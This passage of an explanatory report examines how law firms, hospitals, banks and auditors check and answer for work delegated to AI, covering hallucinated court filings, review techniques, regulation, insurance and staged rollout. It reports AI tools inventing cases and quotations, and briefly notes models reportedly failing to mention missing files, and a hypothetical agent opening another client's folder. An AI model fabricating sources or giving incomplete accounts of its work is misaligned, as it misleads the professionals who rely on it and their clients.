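Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the oldest and most prestigious law firms in the United States. On 9 April 2026, it filed an emergency motion for provisional relief in the New York bankruptcy court. It was acting for liquidators whom authorities in the British Virgin Islands had appointed to take charge of assets belonging to Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose founder faces American charges of running a global scam operation.

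According to Legal Cheek (2026), the opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of restructuring at Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to Judge Martin Glenn on 18 April to apologise, and acknowledged that the errors included AI hallucinations.

A New York Times report, syndicated as The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), describes a three-page ledger of around three dozen errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and several related documents. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that weren't in the cases. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall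 Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* notes that some were clerical errors not caused by AI, and Dietderich wrote that the hallucinations were confined to the motion.

Sullivan & Cromwell had more safeguards than most firms. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes Dietderich as saying that the firm tracked and verified completion. The training included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the office manual also required lawyers to check all AI-generated citations and other work before sending anything to a court or client. The firm had a separate process for reviewing citations, whether a person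 or AI had produced them.

Two layers of review failed. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, so the first check of the model's output either didn't happen or fell well short of what the manual required. The citation review then missed the invented material, along with other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. The second failure is more worrying for other customers, because a firm has a later review in case people ignore the policy under deadline pressure, as it expects some will. The citation reviewers may have looked less carefully because they assumed a trained colleague had already verified every citation.

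The lawyers at Boies Schiller who found the errors had everything a reviewer needs. They knew the law, they could look up the cases, and they had a strong incentive to find fault. Nobody had assured them that the citations were sound.

Few deliverables are read by an opponent looking for errors. No opposing lawyer will check the contract table before the client buys the factory, and a supplier that knows about the missed clause may prefer to keep quiet until after the sale.

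### What the count of court cases shows

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions in which someone relied on material an AI model had invented. It contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the total at more than 2,000 on 17 November, including more than 800 that involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others involved people representing themselves, who had no professional reviewer.

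Vaquill counted 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The fall could mean that lawyers are checking more carefully, that newer tools invent fewer cases, or that the remaining errors are harder for judges and opponents to notice.

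The database can't be used to calculate how often reviewers catch errors. It contains errors that the person filing the document missed and someone else later spotted. It leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody caught, and Charlotin says he isn't tracking all fake citations. In some of the cases, the court issued only a warning, not a punishment.

The database is more useful for seeing which kinds of error reviewers miss. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because LawDistrict could only study errors that somebody had noticed, and a fake case is easier to notice than a subtly misdescribed real one.

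### Source links and record checks

Fabricated citations are the easiest of these errors to prevent. Citation Lookup, a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project, shows whether a cited case exists, and a version for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. By LawDistrict's figures, checking that cited cases exist would catch about half the errors. Software could also catch many false quotations by searching for the quoted words in the opinion. Misrepresented cases are harder to catch because, as Hicks explains, somebody has to read the case to see whether it supports the point.

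She adds two kinds of mistake that are even harder to catch. A cited case can be real and correctly described but no longer good law. A lawyer can discover this with a citator, a service that tracks later decisions. A brief can also concede a point the client didn't need to give up, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

For the contract table, a program could confirm that every quoted clause appears word for word in the right contract and that each of the 500 files has a row. It should run before the lawyer starts, so that she doesn't have to check these things herself. The program can't do much to check a "no clause" entry, because there is no quotation to test.

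Many AI tools now attach to each statement a link to the source passage. This should help, because people defer more when checking is difficult. But reviewers still have to follow the links and read the passages, and a page full of links can look well researched even if the sources don't support it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations for an AI's decisions don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Links aren't quite the same as explanations, so this is only indirect evidence against links.

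Access to real sources also doesn't stop a model from making errors, as the Stanford study of legal research tools found. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a more recent example, *United States v. Farris*. Vaquill reports that a lawyer in that case admitted using CoCounsel, a research product made for lawyers, and that the appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

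### Planting errors

A firm can measure its own catch rate with the method from the mammogram study. The firm takes rows that a lawyer has already verified, changes some of the answers, and sends the table for review without saying which answers it changed. Airports similarly project fake images of weapons onto baggage screeners' displays.

Suppose the firm plants 20 false "no clause" entries and the reviewer finds 16. Her catch rate is 80%, though with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The firm can also use this rate to estimate how many real errors remain in the table. If she found 12 real errors in the same review, and real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the table originally had about 12/0.8 = 15 real errors, so about three remain.

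Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to expect mistakes, which they otherwise lose when a model becomes very accurate. In theory, reviewers should then catch a larger share of errors, but there is little direct evidence that lawyers or accountants reviewing AI work do.

The method fails if the planted errors are too obvious. A reviewer who finds every invented supplier name may still miss a clause hidden in a schedule, so the best errors to plant are real ones from earlier deals. Somebody also has to record each planted error and reverse them all so that none reaches the client.

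### Sampling and choosing by risk

A lawyer could pick 50 of the 500 contracts at random and read them in full instead of skimming every row. This works well for finding widespread faults. If the agent's definition of a change-of-control clause is too narrow and gives wrong answers for 30 contracts, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. One such error should be enough to make the firm check the definition.

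Random sampling is much worse at finding isolated errors. If five unrelated contracts are wrong, the sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them, and a 10% chance of including the one that matters most. If a sample of 50 contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the 3/n rule. The firm can use sampling to estimate roughly how accurate the table is, but most of the errors will still be there.

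Risk-based review puts the most effort where a missed error would do the most harm. The lawyer reads all thirty contracts that the factory depends on, whatever the model reported, and the firm accepts lighter checks on the rest. He et al. recommend a similar approach for software, with the company deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

This depends on somebody ranking the risks correctly. A contract for a cheap valve may look unimportant even though only one company makes the valve. The firm could instead rank rows by the model's own confidence, but Rabanser and colleagues found that some recent models are no better than older ones at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

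Reviewers left to decide what to check closely may not base that choice on risk. Newcomers' work should normally get closer review, but *On Autopilot?* found that people approved AI-assisted changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when the changes came from developers with little stake in the code than when they came from core members of the project. The pattern was reversed for purely human work.

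### A second model as checker

A second model can check a 500-row table against every contract, which no lawyer will do. Suppose ten rows are wrong, and the second model flags eight of them along with about 5% of the correct rows, or roughly 25. The lawyer then has 33 rows to read closely, and about one in four contains an error. She can manage that many, and errors are frequent enough to keep her attention.

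The lawyer is now less likely to find the other two errors, because two models have marked those rows as fine. If both models overlook restrictions under "assignment", the checker will approve the rows that most need a lawyer. This is a realistic worry even with models from different companies, because Kim and colleagues found that two models often choose the same wrong answer. The firm can reduce the overlap by giving the checker a different task, such as listing every provision that might restrict a sale without seeing the first model's answer. A program could then compare the two lists.

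There is little evidence from workplaces. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review covered most of the code, and the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the researchers didn't compare similar code with and without automated review. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but they worried about relying on it too much. Those who used it were no less likely to struggle with the volume of reviews than those who didn't.

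### People miss errors in human work too

Supporters of delegation could fairly object that nobody holds people to this standard. Partners skim associates' work, and Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review missed human mistakes as well as AI ones. The doctors in the hospital study described earlier also made errors in the summaries they wrote themselves. A 50% catch rate is alarming only if the firm would have caught a larger share of the errors in a table made by junior lawyers.

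The objection is reasonable, and the experiments don't fully answer it. In the mammogram study, every suggestion was labeled as AI, so the results can't show whether radiologists would have followed a respected colleague's wrong suggestions just as often. The records from He and colleagues also suggest that reviewers' workload matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the code.

There are still reasons to expect model errors to be harder to catch than human errors. A partner usually knows which associate is careless with schedules, and can ask him how he read a clause. Rushed human work often looks rushed, whereas a model can write a wrong entry as fluently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no direct test of this. Because models produce work so quickly, reviewers also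 often have less time for each page than before.

The law firm could test, at modest cost, whether its reviewers catch fewer errors when they believe the model did the work. It would plant the same 20 errors in two copies of an old contract table, label one as the work of junior lawyers and the other as the model's, and give them to different reviewers. With only 20 errors in each copy, a small difference could be due to chance. But if reviewers found 15 errors in one copy and five in the other, that would suggest the label affects how well they review.

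## Who answers for delegated work, and what do the rules require?

When a reviewer misses a model's error, the professional who signed the work usually has to answer for it. Law, medicine and auditing share a principle, much older than AI, that professionals may delegate a task but keep the duty to see that it is done properly. A partner is responsible for a model's research just as she is for a trainee's.

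Answering for work can mean facing a court or regulator, or compensating whoever lost money. These consequences don't always fall on the same person. In the New York case described below, a lawyer broke the rules and his client lost the lawsuit.

### The duty to check

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of American lawyers, applied this principle to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion is influential but not binding, because it interprets the ABA's model rules, which states adapt into binding ones. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's limits, protect clients' confidences, and check the output independently. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

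One of its examples is close to the contract review. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the documents and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how many documents to test, which matters because a tool that found all 40 clauses in a past deal could still miss one in fourteen.

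Under the opinion, lawyers must disclose their use of AI when a client asks or when the output will influence a significant decision in the matter. They also need informed consent before giving confidential information to a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The factory buyer will rely on the contract table to decide whether to go ahead, so a cautious firm would tell the buyer how the table was made.

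Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, set out a stricter duty for legal research in England. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. They have the same duty when they rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they would when relying on a trainee's work.

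In that case, a junior barrister named Sarah Forey had cited five cases that didn't exist in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI. The court didn't decide whether she had, but said she had either included the fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed her, didn't normally check citations that barristers supplied. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs, so relying on a specialist did not protect the centre.

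Sharp also said that managing partners and heads of chambers (the offices barristers share) must take practical steps to ensure that everyone understands these duties, and that judges in similar hearings will ask whether they have done so.

The judgment concerns legal research, so it doesn't settle whether testing a tool on a sample is enough for 500 contracts. By analogy, though, the authoritative source for a "no clause" entry is the contract itself, so an English partner who relied on the ABA's example would be taking some risk.

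### Three rounds of AI review

Some firms might hope to meet the duty by having a second AI tool check the first. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case before Judge Failla, a defendant's lawyer described doing this three times. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, represented Affable Avenue. Of the 60 cases he cited in a June 2025 brief, 14 did not exist.

Feldman testified that he found cases through Google, ran some of his arguments through the research tool vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

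Failla didn't believe much of this. She added that even if she had, Feldman would still have broken Rule 11, the federal rule that requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. At a minimum, they must read the cases they cite. The number of AI checks made no difference, because none of them involved Feldman reading a case.

Feldman filed two more documents with false citations after Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, had warned him about the first. On 5 February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. She attributed the misconduct to Feldman, but under a 1962 Supreme Court decision, a lawyer's acts bind the client. The court will assess damages later.

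MacMull, who found the false citations, asked for $43,086.59 in fees and costs. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that Failla awarded him $38,877.59 on 9 October. She accepted his rate of $575 an hour but cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. The fees MacMull claimed represent about 73 hours of work, much of it spent investigating another lawyer's citations and trying to recover the cost.

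The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against Feldman, its lawyer. If Feldman could not afford the full $43,000, Affable may not recover much of the cost of losing the whole case unless he has insurance that covers it.

*Flycatcher* is an extreme case. Failla imposed the default because Feldman kept filing false citations and wouldn't explain them honestly. So a lawyer who makes one mistake and promptly corrects it should expect far milder treatment, but that lawyer has the same duty to read the cases.

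It is harder to tell who is responsible when several people work on a document. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes an Illinois case in which a partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer said he didn't consider checking cases to be part of his final review. Each lawyer could assume someone else had checked them. In December 2025, the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and one lawyer to pay $10,000. The court gave the most weight to what the lawyers did after they had time to discover and disclose the errors.

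Keckley (2026) reported in November that a Delaware magistrate judge had found three lawyers in breach of conduct rules over AI-generated authorities. The judge sanctioned only two of them, after the local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. To avoid such disputes, a firm could write down who checks the citations and how long before the deadline that person gets the draft.

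### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its legal category of "high-risk" is much narrower than "high-stakes".

Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly. Suppliers must also test these systems before putting them on the market.

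Article 26 requires customers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Customers must also tell individuals when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them in one of the areas the Act lists. Article 26 does not require customers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, so a hospital or employer could appoint a well-trained reviewer with full authority without knowing whether she catches one error in five or four in five.

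In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

The high-risk uses most relevant to professional work are:

- screening job applicants, and evaluating or managing employees;
- assessing an individual's creditworthiness;
- assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance;
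- deciding who is eligible for public benefits;
- helping a judge to research facts and law or apply the law to a case;
- medical software that needs an outside assessment before sale.

The list does not include reviewing supplier contracts, drafting a brief for a private client, valuing a company or auditing its accounts. Drafting clinical notes is generally not on it either, unless the software also does something that makes it a medical device. The same research tool can therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but outside these articles when lawyers use it. Systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks within the listed areas are also exempt, unless they profile people.

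### American banks

For 15 years, American banks that used statistical models relied on a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. It recommended that people independent of a model's developers challenge its assumptions, validate it and monitor its results. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

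The new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring, clear responsibilities and vendor products. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. It also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, so regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

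The guidance therefore gives a bank detailed advice on validating an ordinary statistical model that scores loan applications, but none on validating an agent that reads the applicant's accounts and writes the credit memo. Yet Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a later OCC report saying that banks may consider expanding generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". The OCC report also warned that methods for validating such systems were still evolving.

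Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm behind the flawed bankruptcy motion, advises that general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of these tools. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* adds that regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law caused by poor model management. A bank would therefore be wise to test an agent, but it must decide for itself what testing is sufficient.

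The regulators also plan to ask banks formally about their use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. Such a request imposes no new rules but can lead to them, according to The Financial Express' *US Bank Regulators Ramp Up Scrutiny of AI Use at Financial Companies*.

### Clinical software and audits

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Depending on the risk, the developer may have to give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can be exempt if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly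 doesn't qualify for the exemption. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

Congress in effect accepted a doctor's ability to check the software as a substitute for testing it before sale. The mammogram study casts some doubt on this substitution, because its radiologists could see every image and still followed many wrong suggestions. The exemption depends on whether the doctor can review the software's reasoning, and no one is required to find out how often doctors do.

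The FDA's rules mostly concern the product. State law governs who may prescribe, and a doctor who approves a prescription renewal answers for it even if software suggested it. States can make exceptions to their own laws, as Utah has in its programme for AI prescription renewals. They can also require disclosure, and since January 2025 California has required clinics to label AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

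American audit standards impose the same duties on auditors whether or not they use AI. The engagement partner is responsible for the audit and must have enough appropriate evidence for the opinion. The audit file must show who did the work and who reviewed it, in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work. A firm must normally keep the file for seven years. If an AI agent reports that it has matched 10,000 invoices to payments but leaves no record of how, its report is of little use to the partner as evidence.

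In June 2025, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on documenting AI tools. Its accompanying review found that the six largest audit firms had procedures for approving automated tools before use. However, they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality and couldn't readily show whether audits were better or worse afterwards.

The table compares what these rules require. "Client" here includes a patient or an individual who is the subject of a decision.

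| Rules | Testing before use | Named overseer | Records | Disclosure to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Not required, but can justify lighter checking | Lawyer on the matter, with managers responsible for policies | No specific AI record | If asked, or if the output influences a significant decision |
| *Ayinde* | No, but lawyers must check research against authoritative sources | No AI overseer, but leaders must ensure compliance | No specific AI record | Not addressed |
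| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes, by the supplier | Yes, assigned by the customer | Logs for at least six months | Yes, for decisions about individuals in listed areas |
| US bank guidance | Recommended for ordinary models; generative AI outside scope | Clear roles recommended for ordinary models | Recommended for ordinary models | No |
| FDA device rules | Evidence from the developer for many devices; none for exempt software | No | Mainly the developer's | No general duty to tell patients about AI |
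| US audit standards | No specific AI test | Engagement partner | Yes, detailed | No specific AI duty |

None of these rules requires a customer to show, before delegating a task, that the model and its reviewer together make few enough serious errors. The contract review is outside both the EU's high-risk list and the bank guidance, so its main safeguard is the lawyer's duty of care.

### Following a loss

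A breach of professional duty doesn't automatically entitle the client to compensation. Deloitte Australia wrote a report for Australia's employment department on a system for penalising welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. After an academic at the University of Sydney noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, Deloitte corrected it in October 2025, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

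A refund covers only the client's fee, but bad advice can cost the client far more. Suppose the contract table has a wrong "no clause" entry for a cheap valve that only one company makes. The supplier could then end the contract after the sale, and the client could lose $5 million while the factory is idle.

To recover its loss from the law firm, the client would normally have to prove that the firm was careless and that this caused the loss. If the firm had tested the model on past deals, read the thirty contracts that seemed most important and sampled the rest, a court might decide that it had taken reasonable care, in which case the client would bear the loss. So a professional who answers for the work does not necessarily pay for every error.

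If the firm was careless, its professional indemnity insurance should pay most of the claim. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer in the firm's name, but it would face the same liability cap as the firm. The next table assumes that the firm pays the first $100,000 of any claim, that it could raise $1 million without insurance, and that the client recovers everything it is owed up to that point.

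| What happened | Client bears | Firm bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm took reasonable care | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The firm was careless and its policy pays | Nothing | $100,000 | $4.9 million |
| The firm was careless and its policy excludes AI | $4 million | $1 million | Nothing |

If the developer's contract capped its liability at a year's fees, say $60,000, a successful claim against it would recover at most 1.2% of the loss. The client has no contract with the developer, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses without one.

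The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective software could claim compensation from its developer without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It protects individuals against injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a company that lost money on a factory couldn't claim under it.

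### What insurers will cover

The situation in the third row of that table is becoming more realistic. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover injuries and property damage but not usually bad professional advice. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse a claim about a missed clause even if the clause was missed because a lawyer never opened the contract.

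American Banker's *Regulators' Guidance on Model Risk Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies and a 978% increase in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure doesn't show how often clients sue over delegated work, because the count starts before ChatGPT existed and covers much more than professional errors.

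Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and some want the system tested first. Armilla, which arranges policies through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses a model before covering it and offers to pay if the model later performs below the assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its cover for agents to a standard that includes independent testing.

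Unlike most of the sector rules, these tests give customers an outsider who loses money if the assessment is too generous. But the insurance may not cover every mistake the tool makes. Suppose an insurer finds that a tool catches 95% of change-of-control clauses. If the rate later drops to 85%, a policy against declining performance might pay. If the tool keeps missing 5%, it is performing as expected and the policy might not pay, even though the clause in the valve contract could easily be among those it misses. A firm should ask whether a policy covers an individual client's loss or only a drop in average performance.

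It should also ask its existing insurer, in writing, whether its professional policy covers work that a model did and a lawyer reviewed, and whether the lawyer must review every row or only a sample.

### Who should pay?

There is a good case for leaving liability with the professional. The law firm decides which contracts to delegate, what the agent may open, which effort setting to pay for, and how carefully to check the table. It knows, or could find out, that the valve has only one supplier. The developer knows none of this. If the developer had to pay for every missed clause, firms would have less reason to check, and it would probably raise prices for everyone or forbid legal work. Clients also benefit from having one party to sue, instead of a firm and a developer blaming each other.

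One argument for shifting some of the liability to the developer is that its marketing invited the use that caused the loss. This applies when a company advertises its model for the most demanding professional work and tells customers to delegate with more confidence. The developer also has test results that customers never see, and it can fix a fault for everyone at once. Suppose a model systematically overlooks restrictions in a contract's "assignment" clause. If 1,000 firms each spend $20,000 on extra checks, they spend $20 million in total. If the developer could fix the fault for $2 million, making it liable would give it a reason to do so, at a much lower total cost. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider".

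By the same reasoning, the firm would answer for errors caused by the manufacturer's bad scans, a vague instruction or a missing side letter, because the developer can't easily prevent them. A sensible division would make the firm responsible for its choice of task, its instructions and any check a careful lawyer would make. The developer would be responsible for serious faults it knew about and didn't disclose, and for specific performance claims that turn out to be false.

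The developer's disclosures would then matter a great deal. OpenAI reportedly warned that its GPT-6.2 models sometimes failed to mention missing files in simulated workplace tests. A firm that has read this warning can use a program to check that the agent opened all 500 contracts, so it would be hard to blame OpenAI if the firm skipped this check. If a developer kept such a finding to itself, the firm would have a much better argument that the developer should share the loss.

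The hardest cases involve faults that nobody knew about and no reasonable check would have found. Because neither side was careless, the client bears the loss under ordinary negligence rules. Making the developer strictly liable would spread those losses across all its customers, which seems fairer to the client. But a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers are least willing to cover that kind of loss.

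Customers can limit their risk before legislators settle who answers for delegated work. A large law firm might negotiate a warranty that the model will miss no more than a stated share of clauses on an agreed set of contracts, and a liability cap closer to the size of the firm's deals. A lawyer who practises alone will probably have to accept the standard terms, so she would do better to delegate only work she has time to check.

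## How do organisations build the case for handing over a task?

Before an organisation delegates a consequential task, it should be able to show why it expects the results to be good enough. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil do this with an assurance case, a written argument supported by evidence that a system is acceptable for one stated use. Pan and colleagues adapt this idea to AI as a "reliability case", which they say should state when its evidence expires.

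### Writing the claim down

"The agent is good at contracts" is too vague to test. A usable claim covers one task, one model version, one harness and one setting. The law firm's case might look like this:

| Part | Contract review |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English-language supplier contracts outside the client's critical list, this version of the agent, with these instructions, tools and effort setting, misses no more than 3% of change-of-control clauses |
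| Argument | At that rate, missed clauses cost less than a fuller review would. A lawyer reads the critical contracts, a program confirms that the agent opened every file, and a sample would probably reveal a widespread fault |
| Evidence | Results on past and live deals, reviewers' results on planted errors, and the agent's logs |
| Conditions that void it | A new model version, instruction or tool, a new kind of contract, or a missed clause that nobody can explain |

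Pan and colleagues count unacceptable conduct as a failure even when the answer is right, so an agent that opened another client's folder would fail no matter how good its table was. But they count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks support for an answer and refers the question to a person. The firm would still need to limit such referrals, because an agent that marked every row "needs a lawyer" would avoid failure without saving any time.

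The people who write an assurance case usually want the project to go ahead, so someone else should try to refute the case. In the contract review, a critic might start with the critical list, because the argument depends on it and testing the agent would not reveal errors in it.

### Five stages

The usual way to collect the evidence is to increase the agent's authority in stages:

1. Test on past work. The agent repeats finished jobs for which the organisation already knows the answers.
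2. Run beside staff. The agent does live work, but staff do the same work independently and nobody uses the agent's version.
3. Act with full review. The organisation uses the agent's work after a professional has checked all of it.
4. Act with sampled review. A professional checks the riskiest items and a random sample of the rest.
5. Act with monitoring. The agent's work takes effect without prior review, and people watch the logs, complaints and later corrections.

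Before each stage, the organisation should decide which results would allow the agent to move to the next stage and which would require it to return to an earlier one. Otherwise, people who have grown used to the savings will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### The contract review, stage by stage

The figures in this example are invented, but a firm could replace them with its own. Suppose a lawyer costs $200 an hour and takes half an hour to read a contract, so reading all 500 takes 250 hours and costs $50,000. About 8% of the contracts, or 40 per deal, contain a change-of-control clause. The client has listed 30 contracts that the factory depends on, and missing a clause in one of them would cost $5 million. Missing one in any of the other 470 would cost about $5,000, mostly because the supplier's consent would be obtained late.

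The firm can immediately rule out delegating the 30 critical contracts. Leaving one to the agent saves $100, so delegation would pay only if the agent missed fewer than 0.025% of clauses. The firm would need about 12,000 clauses, or 300 deals, without a miss to show this by the 3/n rule. A lawyer therefore reads these contracts at every stage, and the agent provides a second reading.

| Stage | Lawyer hours per deal | What permits the next step | What sends the agent back |
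|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past deals | Disagreements only | At most one miss in 160 clauses | A failed test means new instructions and fresh deals |
| 2. Beside staff | 250 | Upper bound on the miss rate still below 3% | More misses than the lawyers |
| 3. Full review | 62 | Bound still below 3%, and reviewers find at least 16 of 20 planted errors | An unopened file or a new kind of error |
| 4. Sampled review | 40 | Ten deals with no miss in the sample | One missed clause in the sample |
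| 5. Monitoring | 15 | None | Any missed clause, or any change to the agent |

In the first stage, the agent misses nine of the 160 clauses in four past deals, seven of them because the restriction appears under "assignment". The firm rewrites the agent's instructions to fit those deals, so it needs different deals to show that the new instructions work. On four other past deals, the agent misses one of 160 clauses, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 3%. Where the agent disagrees with the old table, a lawyer rereads the contract in case the old answer was wrong.

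The firm then runs the agent beside its lawyers on two live deals. The lawyers find 76 clauses and the agent finds 80, with 75 in common, so there are at least 81. Of these, the agent missed one and the lawyers missed five. This stage saves nothing, but it shows the firm how often its own lawyers miss clauses, which it probably didn't know. The comparison can't reveal clauses that both missed. The agent has now missed two clauses in 241, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 2.6%.

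In the third stage, a lawyer spends six minutes on each of the 470 ordinary rows, reading the provisions that the agent quotes. Including the critical contracts, the review takes 62 hours and saves $37,600 per deal. If the lawyer makes few corrections, the agent may be accurate or the lawyer may be careless, so the firm plants 20 errors to test her. She finds 16, a catch rate of 80%. Over three deals with 120 clauses in total, reviewers find one real miss. At that catch rate they may have overlooked another, so the firm counts two. This brings the total to four misses in 361 clauses, which gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the miss rate.

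In the fourth stage, a lawyer reads 50 randomly chosen "no clause" contracts in full instead of checking every row. This saves another $4,400 per deal, but the sample will include only about 12% of the missed clauses, whereas the full review caught about 80%. The change saves money overall if the agent misses fewer than about 3.4% of clauses, so the firm set its limit at 3%. At the miss rate measured so far, only about one deal in twenty should have a missed clause in its sample, so a single miss is a good reason to return to full review. If a fault made the agent miss a quarter of all clauses, the sample would reveal it about 70% of the time.

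These figures assume that the critical list is right. If one of the 470 ordinary contracts belonged on it, the break-even rate would fall from 3.4% to about 1.1%, and the firm wouldn't have enough evidence to justify sampled review. Going through the suppliers with the factory's production manager for an afternoon might strengthen the case more than running a dozen more test deals.

Moving to the fifth stage, where sampling ends, would save another 25 hours, or $5,000 per deal. A fault that made the agent miss a quarter of the clauses would cost about $47,000, so sampling saves money only if such faults affect more than about 15% of deals. They should be rarer than that if nobody has changed the agent. On cost alone, the firm could stop sampling after ten clean deals, but nobody would then read any of the 470 ordinary contracts before the partner signed the report, and one mistake in the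 critical list could cost far more than the sampling. A cautious firm would keep sampling and leave only the sorting of documents to the agent.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic has run a pilot in Utah in which an AI system decides whether to renew existing prescriptions. Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months if the company followed the plan in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

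The agreement sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
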